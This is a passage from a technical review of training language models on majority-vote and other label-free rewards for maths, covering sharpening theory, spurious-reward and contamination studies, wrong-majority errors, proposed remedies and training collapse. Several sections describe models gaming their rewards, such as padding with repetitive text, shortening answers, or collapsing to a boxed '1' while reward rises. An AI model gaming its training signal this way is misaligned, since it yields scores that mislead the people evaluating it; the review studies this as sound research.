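This is sharpening, training that concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. When the leading answers are close, rewarding the agreement share sharpens more slowly than rewarding a match with the majority label. In the example with shares of 0.50 and 0.31, an ideal update with β = 1 would multiply the odds of answer 25 over answer 40 by 1.2 with the agreement share and by 2.7 with the majority label.

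He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the probability p of the initial majority answer towards 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The remaining gap, 1 − p, then shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). With β = 1, the gap would fall to about 37% of its previous size with each update.

The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability that goes from 40% to 45%, then 47.5%, then 48.75% rises at every step but never passes 50%. The proof in the appendix in fact uses a stronger assumption, that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal one. Near the end of training, the gap then shrinks by this factor at each step:

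1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

This equals e^(−1/β) only if η is 1, which means every update reaches its ideal result. If β is 1 and each update covers a tenth of the distance to that result, the gap shrinks by about 6% per step instead of 63%. Even ideal updates approach the stated rate only gradually, and in the example that starts at 40%, the first three updates leave 59%, 47% and 41% of the previous gap.

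The calculation also resets the reference model after every update. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the ideal probability with β = 1 would be 64%, and further training on the same label would not raise it. The theorem therefore describes training without a constraint that keeps the model close to the original.

The assumption of a stable majority is safer with more samples. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less likely answer wins a vote of nine rollouts 38% of the time. Several such wins early in training could put that answer in the lead permanently, whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues checked their assumptions on four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 rollouts each, enough to make such reversals rare. The majority answers never changed, and their probabilities rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

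### How accuracy can rise without outside information

Work on self-consistency showed that a model's most common answer across several responses is often more likely to be right than the answer from a single response. Sharpening can train the model to give, in one response, the answer it would previously have chosen by vote.

Suppose a test has ten problems. On six of them, a model gives the correct answer half the time, and no other answer is as common. On each of the other four, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer, its most common, 40% of the time. A single response is right 34% of the time, but a majority vote over many responses gets six of the ten problems right. If training makes the model always give its initial majority answer, its average accuracy rises to 60%. The model learns no new solutions, and it stops getting the other four problems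 right even occasionally.

Zuo and colleagues found that training could raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial vote, which on this account should be a ceiling. On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more accurate than the original model's vote over 16 responses, by more than 20 percentage points.

The theorem treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. Learning to answer one problem more reliably could therefore improve the model's answers to another and change that problem's majority answer. Because the method recomputes its labels at every step, it would then train the model on the improved answer. Zuo and colleagues favour this explanation.

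The original model may also have been failing for reasons that had little to do with maths. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9%, lower than its 36.3% on the third level. Its responses to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it scored 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens. The original model probably kept writing after it had answered, or gave its answer in the wrong form. Such failures also make the initial vote less accurate, so it is easier for the trained model to exceed it.

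### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training can fix problems like these, it might raise scores even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. For the majority reward, they set the labels before training by majority vote over 64 responses per question. For the wrong-label reward, they kept only the questions that vote had gotten wrong and rewarded the model for matching the wrong answer it had produced. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

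| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority label | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority label | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority labels beat random rewards by less than six points, so a large gain on this model and this test is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the votes. Training with wrong labels also came within five points of training with correct ones. This weakens a result that Zuo and colleagues emphasize, that their method nearly matched training on MATH-500 with correct answers.

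Random rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models in the same experiments and sometimes made them worse. Researchers have proposed several reasons why Qwen is different.

Shao and colleagues point to a tendency to write Python code mid-solution without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, to 64.4%.

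In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO. Clipping blocks further increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value before the update, and further decreases once it reaches 0.8 times that value. Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel out until the probability reaches one of these limits. A token that starts at 50% can pass either limit, at 40% or 60%. A token that starts at 85% can fall below its lower limit of 68%, where only upward pushes have an effect, but it cannot reach its upper limit of 102%. On average, training therefore favours tokens that were already very likely. When the team turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

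Another possibility is that the model saw the test questions and their answers during its original training, which is known as contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also completed 42% of the AMC problems and six of the 30 from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or from a set of problems published in May 2025.

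Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random and wrong-majority rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding incorrect answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But a habit that helps with the word problems in MATH-500 may not help with long arithmetic expressions. They also measured that the model was less sure of its tokens on the ten-step expressions, so clipping would have had less to amplify. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on every kind of problem, but it doesn't establish why they help on MATH-500.

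Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorized answers in Qwen2.5. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training questions were not contaminated. Uncontaminated training questions would not rule out memorized test answers, and some of the training questions come from AMC and AIME, two sources that Qwen could partly complete from memory.

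The strongest evidence against an explanation specific to Qwen comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which took a partly trained OLMo-2 model and trained it further with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. When the prompts included an instruction to solve a maths problem and give the answer in a set format, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the cause as unresolved.

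### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that the gains from agreement will disappear under different conditions.

| Control | What it detects | Studies that used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random or wrong labels | Gains that don't depend on correct labels | Shao and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Several model families | Gains that depend on one family's habits or training data | Zuo and colleagues; Shao and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |
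| Questions newer than the model | Memorized answers | Shao and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| The best ordinary prompt for the untrained model | Gains from learning the test's format | Wu and colleagues |

The last control, measuring the original model's accuracy properly, takes the least work and can remove much of a reported gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far higher on MATH-500 without its official chat template, the standard text that marks the user's and model's turns. Training with uninformative rewards mostly raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven widely read reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized test results. Most of the papers had understated the original model's accuracy, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original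 did when properly measured.

Differences in measurement also complicate the evidence from other model families. Zuo and colleagues report a gain of 15.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, which would be hard to attribute to anything specific to Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried the same method on ten models and found that it rarely helped those outside the Qwen family. But the two teams reported different scores for the Llama model before training. Zuo and colleagues measured 48.6% and Shao and colleagues 36.8%, a difference of 11.8 points, which is almost as large as the reported gain.

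Shao and colleagues came closest to a full test of majority labels, because they also tested random and wrong labels, trained several model families and used a newer exam. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models they trained, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards, including majority labels, changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, at most little more than one problem in 30. This is weak support for majority labels, but the test was small, and the team fixed its labels before training. Zuo and colleagues update theirs at every step, which should matter most if the vote improves as the model does.

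## When the most common answer is wrong

Updating the labels at every step helps only if later votes can correct a wrong label, which depends on why the vote was wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes. The answer the model would give most often over unlimited rollouts may be wrong. Or that answer may be right, but a limited sample of rollouts happened to favour another. More rollouts make the second error less likely, but in the first case they make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

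### The two errors

Wang and colleagues analyse questions with two possible answers. Let V be the probability that the majority of m rollouts differs from the model's favourite. If the favourite is right, V is also the probability of a wrong label. If the favourite is wrong, the label can be right only when the rollouts miss the favourite, so the probability of a wrong label is 1 − V. With B equal to 1 when the favourite is wrong and 0 when it is right, one formula covers both cases:

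chance of a wrong label = (1 − B) × V + B × (1 − V)

V shrinks quickly as the number of rollouts grows. If γ is the distance between the pass rate and one half:

V ≤ exp(−2 × m × γ²)

The most common answer among the rollouts can differ from the model's most likely answer only if the share of correct rollouts falls on the opposite side of one half from the pass rate, which puts it at least γ away from the pass rate. For m rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the probability of this to at most exp(−2mγ²).

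The table compares two questions, with pass rates of 60% and 40%, so γ is 0.1 for both.

| Rollouts | Upper limit on V | Actual V | Wrong label, pass rate 60% | Wrong label, pass rate 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 74% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| 63 | 28% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 255 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The limit is loose, but it describes the trend correctly. As the number of samples per question grows, the share of wrong labels settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and more sampling doesn't lower it further. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question, both the labels and the training were steadier with more rollouts.

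### Many possible answers

On an open-ended question, the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives it 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. On another question, the correct answer again has 30%, but one common mistake has 35%, and the remaining 35% is scattered over answers that each appear rarely. The pass rate is the same on both questions. If the software breaks ties at random, the correct answer wins the vote about this often:

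| Rollouts | Seven wrong answers at 10% each | One common mistake at 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 69% | 40% |
| 64 | 98% | 31% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 16% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 2% |

The label's reliability depends on the gap between how often the model gives the correct answer and how often it gives the most common wrong one. When the wrong answer is more common, sampling more rollouts makes the label more likely to be wrong. A small sample gives the correct answer a better chance of becoming the label. The update then makes whichever answer was chosen more common.

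### Why rollouts from one model share mistakes

Sampling varies the wording and reasoning steps of each response, but all the rollouts come from the same weights, so even independent samples can share the same errors. Arithmetic slips can produce almost any number, so the wrong answers they cause tend to differ. But leaving out Henry's second stop leads to 40 however the rest of the response is worded. The majority answer on who wrote *Intensity* was also wrong because of a shared mistake.

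Shared mistakes matter more on harder problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions where the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 63% of first votes were wrong. That figure includes both shared mistakes and sampling errors, because each vote used a limited number of rollouts.

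Zuo and colleagues found that many rewards can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show that the share of wrong rewards in that case equals the share of rollouts giving the most common answer plus the share giving the correct one. If 5% of rollouts give the most common answer and 2% give the correct one, only 7% of the rewards are wrong. If the shares are 35% and 30%, 65% of the rewards are wrong. In the second example, rewarding each answer in proportion to its share of the rollouts would reduce the average error to about 0.33, because the correct answer would get partial credit.

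The kind of reward error also matters. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. At the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. When the most common answer is wrong, a consistency reward makes both kinds of error.

### When correct answers disappear during training

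Training on majority labels can make a model stop producing a correct answer that was initially its most common one. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 while three models trained this way. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably and continued to do so. They got worse at another 21.6%, which they could solve at first, and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

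The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%.

The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with that model's average score, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems that got worse, accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points. That alone should have lowered the overall average by about 34 points, and newly learned problems, at only 0.2% of the total, were too few to offset the drop. The measurements may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings. Wang and colleagues also trained this model on MATH-500 and found that it kept or recovered about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved. Differences in training method could explain part of the gap, but the size of the damage remains uncertain.

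Lin and colleagues looked at the problems on which the Llama model ended up worse or had always been wrong. Early in training, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems, and by the last third it received almost none. Selecting problems that ended badly guarantees a low final share, but it doesn't explain why the early share was so high. The model also rarely recovered on problems where it had got worse. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer is still competitive, the correct-answer extinction window.

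They detect it with the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's majority label changed. If the labels for Henry's trip over six steps are 25, 40, 25, 25, 40 and 40, the label changed three times out of a possible five, so the flip rate is 60%. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. For the Llama model on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had collapsed. The collapse came before the visible drop in accuracy, so it could serve as a warning. But the flip rate also falls when the majority label settles on the right answer, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show whether the label is right or wrong.

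Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training:

- It reduces the reward for matching a label that keeps changing.
- While the label is unstable, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It randomly skips updates on problems whose label was once contested and has since become dominant.

With 64 rollouts, the second rule protects any answer with at least 16 votes. A correct answer that the model gives 30% of the time would usually qualify, but one it gives 10% of the time almost never would.

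Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% on four maths benchmarks with TTRL-Guard, compared with 42.3% with ordinary majority labels. Most of the improvement came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a gain of between two and three problems out of 30. The Llama model's average rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the initial pass rate is roughly 30% to 70%, and that settings tuned on one dataset may do harm on another.

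### What each remedy adds to the vote

Wang and colleagues point out that, without outside supervision, one generally can't tell when the most common answer is wrong. If 35% of rollouts on Henry's trip give 40 and 30% give 25, the counts are the same whether or not 40 is correct. Correcting this error therefore requires either outside information or an assumption that some other property of the responses correlates with correctness.

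| Remedy | Main target | What it uses besides the winning answer | Outside information? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified stopping rule | Sampling error | The leader's margin | No |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Sampling error | The size of the majority | No |
| TTRL-Guard | Wrong favourite taking over | How often the label has changed | No |
| SCOPE | Wrong favourite | The model's confidence in each step | No |
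| Dual Consensus | Wrong favourite | Answers from an altered copy of the model | No |
| Co-Reward | Wrong favourite | Answers to a reworded question | Only if another model rewords it |
| RLER | Both errors | The votes of several models | Only from the other models |
| T³RL | Wrong favourite | The results of running code | Yes |
| JURY-RL | Wrong favourite | Proofs | Yes |

### Remedies for sampling error

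A developer can keep sampling until the leader's margin is too large to be luck. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a stopping rule that does this. It stops when the leading answer is significantly ahead of both the runner-up and all the remaining answers combined. The answer it returns is then the model's favourite with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the developer accepts. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts needed is roughly:

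rollouts ≈ 2 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

At a 5% error rate, it takes about 60 rollouts to distinguish a leading answer that appears 30% of the time from a runner-up that appears 10% of the time, and about 1,560 to distinguish 35% from 30%. These counts cover only the comparison with the runner-up. The leader would not also beat the remaining answers combined in either example, so the rule would not certify it.

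The certificate applies to the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If the model gave a common wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, the rule would certify the wrong answer after about 80 rollouts. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also show that training on majority labels widens the most common answer's lead, which reduces the number of rollouts needed to certify it. This reduction also applies when the majority answer is wrong.

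PC-Dr.DPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the number of rollouts fixed and makes smaller updates when the vote is divided. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred response gives the chosen label and the other gives a different answer. For each question, the method calculates:

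β = 2 × share of rollouts giving the most common answer

weight of a pair ∝ ν^(1/β)

ν measures how strongly the current model already prefers the first response in the pair, compared with the model before the update. Suppose two pairs have ν of 0.8 and 0.4. With a 90% majority, the first pair gets 60% of the weight. With a 30% majority, it gets 76%. The model has less left to learn from that pair, so shifting weight to it reduces the likely size of the update, in this case by about 18%.

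However, the comparison model is the one from just before the update. The two models are identical at the start of each update, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and all pairs get equal weight, however divided the vote was. The weighting can matter only after the first gradient step. Still, using a constant β lowered the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The AMC difference is about three problems out of 83.

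The method also chooses the label by how much the previous update raised the probability of the responses giving each answer, instead of by counting votes. When all the responses to a question agree, it stores them and trains on them again if the majority answer later changes. Without this store, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 56.3% on MATH-500 instead of 58.4%. The store helps the model retain unanimous answers whether they are right or wrong.

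Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. These were 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Some wins were large. On the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, ordinary majority labels lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 53.6% to 46.0%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 64.7%. On AIME 2025, almost all the labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were wrong, and agreement rose towards 100% as accuracy fell to zero.

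### Looking for the truth inside the model

Other methods try to use signals from the model itself to overturn the most common answer when it is wrong. SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to rollouts whose reasoning steps the model wrote with high confidence. If 35% of rollouts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the correct one, the correct rollouts need average confidence at least 17% higher to win. This works if the model is less confident when it makes the common mistake, but if it is highly confident in the mistake, the weighting would increase the wrong answer's share of the vote.

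SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and chooses a separate label for each by resampling from the whole pool. Suppose 22 of 64 rollouts give the same wrong answer and 19 give the correct one, all with equal confidence. If each resample contains 64 rollouts, about a third of the subgroups would get the correct answer as their label. Sampling error helps here, because a subgroup can get the correct label only when the most common answer in its resample differs from the most common answer in the pool.

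With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 62.2% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for ordinary majority labels. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 26.4% to 28.2%, although the MATH-500 score fell by 1.3 points.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, test whether an answer survives a disturbance. They sample one set of rollouts from the current model. They then copy the model, take one training step that makes the copy less likely to repeat its most confident tokens, and sample a second set. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two shares:

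score = 2 × p₀ × p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

If the common mistake falls from 35% to 15% in the second set while the correct answer falls only from 30% to 25%, the mistake scores 0.21 and the correct answer 0.27, so the correct answer becomes the label. If the mistake instead falls to 20% and the correct answer to 15%, the scores are 0.25 and 0.20, and the mistake remains the label. Du and colleagues start from the intuition that valid reasoning is more robust to this kind of disturbance. It may be more robust than a mistake that depends on one overconfident phrase, but a misconception that the model can express in many ways could survive just as well.

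Even when the second vote finds the correct answer, the method gives a reward of 0.5 to rollouts that match the original majority. If 30% of rollouts give the correct answer, 35% give the majority's wrong answer and 35% give other answers, the average reward is 0.475. GRPO then gives the majority's wrong answer an advantage of +0.06 and the correct answer +1.31, so training still slightly encourages the mistake.

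Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 maths problems without using the answers, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Majority labels | Co-Reward | Dual Consensus | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.8% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

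Dual Consensus nearly matched training on correct answers for the two smaller models, but closed only about a fifth of the gap for the largest.

Co-Reward, which Du and colleagues list as Co-Rewarding-I, rewards agreement between a model's answers to a question and its answers to a reworded version. Rewording could expose a mistake that depends on phrasing. If the new version of Henry's problem lists the two stops separately, the model may no longer overlook the second one. Rewording is less likely to help when the model lacks a fact or uses a faulty method. Du and colleagues also warn that rewording can change a question's meaning, in which case the two versions should have different answers. In their comparison, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the new versions, so the method did not rely only on the model being trained.

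Co-Reward did worse when models trained directly on the test questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on PC-Dr.DPO, it beat ordinary majority labels in only two of 30 combinations and did worse in 23. Bai and colleagues got better results when they added a vote across reworded questions, so the problem may be how Co-Reward uses the rewording.

### Asking several models

Several models can outvote a mistake that only one of them tends to make. Suppose three models each give the correct answer 30% of the time, and each gives a different wrong answer 35% of the time. When their answers are pooled, the correct answer still has a 30% share and each of those wrong answers has about 12%, so the correct answer is the most common. If all three models instead give the same wrong answer 35% of the time, that answer remains the most common.

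Tan and colleagues use this idea in a method called RLER, which pools the votes of several models. It rewards an answer partly for matching the majority and partly for the share of votes that agree with it, and it gives more weight to the majority when the models are confident. By default, each model trains on a different part of the question set, which helps keep the models different. RLER merges them into one model at the end. Tan and colleagues report results 6.2% better than the best label-free method they compared it with and 3.6% below training with correct answers.

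Merging usually requires models with the same architecture and often the same starting weights, so they probably share many misconceptions. Training them on different questions can more easily reduce the errors they learn during training than the ones they started with.

### Checking votes with code and proofs

Running code can provide evidence that more votes can't. In T³RL, a method from Liao and colleagues, a language model reads each rollout and writes a short Python program to solve the problem again. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout's vote counts five times in the best-performing setting. Suppose 22 rollouts give the common mistake and 19 give the correct answer. If the programs confirm two of the mistakes and ten of the correct answers, the mistake gets 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 votes and the correct answer wins with 9 + 10 × 5 = 59.

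T³RL beat majority labels in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by two to five points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with majority labels, a difference of one or two problems. The result was much clearer on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the task is to work out which. Training on majority labels lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the votes, training raised accuracy to 78.5%.

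Liao and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the second model's knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept almost all of the AIME 2024 gain when they wrote the checking programs themselves, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept less than a fifth. A separate checker that couldn't run code raised that model's score to 18.3%, and running the code added another 2.5 points.

Verification changed the winning answer in 12.9% of cases on MATH-500, 10.8% on AMC and only 5.4% on AIME 2024, although false majorities are most common on the hardest problems. A likely reason is that extra weight can help a correct answer only if some rollouts reach it, and on AIME often very few do.

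A program can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Code that calculates 60 − 20 will confirm the wrong answer that Henry travelled 40 miles between his stops. The usual 1.5-billion-parameter checker judged only about 73% of rollouts correctly, which may be why giving confirmed rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding all the unconfirmed ones. A checker with half a billion parameters often just printed the answer it was meant to test. With that checker, a small Qwen model averaged 14.3% on the three benchmarks, below the 15.7% it reached with ordinary majority labels.

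*JURY-RL* (2026) takes the most common answer and rewards it only if it can be proved correct. Because the proof search can fail even when the answer is correct, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, so allowing several attempts improved the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, checking the two or three most common answers gave no better accuracy than checking only the most common one. This suggests that most of the method's benefit comes from testing the most common answer before rewarding it, and little from finding a correct answer among the less common ones.

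## How agreement rewards collapse as training continues

A model that answers "1" to every question gets the highest possible agreement reward, as does a model that answers every question correctly, because in both cases all the rollouts match. The outcome of training therefore depends on the starting model, the problems, and which solution is easier to learn. Early on, accuracy usually rises with agreement, because the most common answer is often right. If training continues, the model can collapse, meaning that the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

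### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues observed this in Self-Rewarded Training, their version of reinforcement learning on majority labels. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems. The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of problems and averaged its accuracy across AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

On 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, training on majority labels worked about as well as training on correct answers. On the 17,398 harder problems in DAPO, it did so only at first. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then fell. As it fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed "1".

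At 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover only 55% of DAPO. Accuracy therefore began to fall before the model had seen every problem once, so repeated training on the same problems can't have been the cause. Training the model to give consistent answers to some problems must have changed its answers to others.

Whether training collapsed depended on the problems as well as the model. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different original training, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did collapse on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the data.

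### Different rewards fail in different ways

He et al. tested whether better training settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that don't use correct answers, and varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

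One reward was the probability of the whole response. This probability shrinks with every added token, so the model learned to write answers that were too short.

Two other rewards, which averaged the model's certainty over the tokens of a response, led to repetition. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 0.5. Adding 400 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01 would lower the average to 0.11 without improving the solution.

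Majority voting compares only final answers, so a model can't raise its reward by shortening or padding its responses. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly. Self-certainty, which rewards the model for next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, was the most robust to changes in settings but improved accuracy less.

With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem but stayed stable with eight for a full pass of about 270 steps. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that more rollouts made training steadier, but they trained on AMC, which has far fewer problems.

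The model collapsed within 20 steps when He and colleagues updated its weights after every problem in a batch of 64 instead of once per batch. They attribute this to outdated rewards, since the model changes before the later updates use them. But 20 steps then included 1,280 updates instead of 20, so the additional training may also have sped up the collapse.

### Training on a few problems

He et al. trained the model in 25 separate runs, each on a single MATH-500 problem. In 22 runs, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its greedy-decoded answer was correct. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The runs used a certainty reward rather than a majority vote, but the result matches the sharpening that the convergence theorem predicts for majority votes.

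They then trained on six other problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. The answers to two problems outside the training data still went from wrong to right, but the same two had improved in the first experiment, so sharpening was already known to help with them. The test shows that sharpening can spread to new problems, but not how often it helps.

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping the batch size at 32 and the length at 600 steps.

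| Training problems | Average uses of each problem | Result with majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

In three runs with different random seeds, the model never collapsed when trained on 32 problems and always did when trained on 512. Training on 32 problems didn't cause collapse even when the labels were wrong. In one run, the researchers chose problems on which more than 40% of the original model's 64 responses gave the same wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. The labels can't have taught the model correct answers to the training problems, so the gain may have come from better formatting or habits, as with the wrong labels that Shao and colleagues tested. A run with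 random rewards would have helped check this.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour on those problems without shifting it in general. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That difference seems small given how different the outcomes were. Shafayat et al. propose that with few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each. All the rewards for a problem are then equal, and training stops before the model can learn to give one answer to everything.

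### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models this idea mathematically. Each problem has two possible answers. The language model's preference between them depends on both a parameter for that problem and a parameter shared by all problems, such as a general bias towards answering "1".

With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects signal from every problem. A larger set therefore slows the process of settling on separate answers but not the growth of a shared bias. If the bias grows large enough before the problems settle, they all tip towards the same answer. This happens above a critical number of problems:

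critical number ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × G)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, G shrinks as the model's initial confidence rises, and 2.6 comes from simulations. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each vote uses three rollouts. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, the critical number of problems is about 500, and at 73% it is about 4,500. Above 79%, the model shouldn't collapse with any number of problems. The value of λ is arbitrary, so these are not thresholds for real language models.

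Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. The theory ranked individual runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed. A bonus for a varied overall mix of answers stopped the model from favouring one answer, but a different shared pattern then took over, and accuracy still suffered.

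Another result from Shafayat and colleagues fits the role of confidence. They trained on the third of DAPO problems where the model's initial majorities were largest, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes. He and colleagues saw collapse with far fewer problems, 512, although the two teams used different models. Shafayat's team also saw no collapse on the third that the original model solved most often. The reward on those problems quickly settled near 0.9, which probably left the model little to learn.

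### How a loss of variety disables the vote

A vote can correct a mistake only while some rollouts still give a different answer. Suppose 31 of 32 rollouts on Henry's trip answer 40 and one gives the correct answer, 25. The majority label is 40, so GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of −5.57 and each wrong one +0.18. The rarer the correct answer becomes, the larger the penalty for each rollout that gives it. Once all 32 rollouts answer 40, every advantage is zero, and only a change learned from other problems could bring 25 back.

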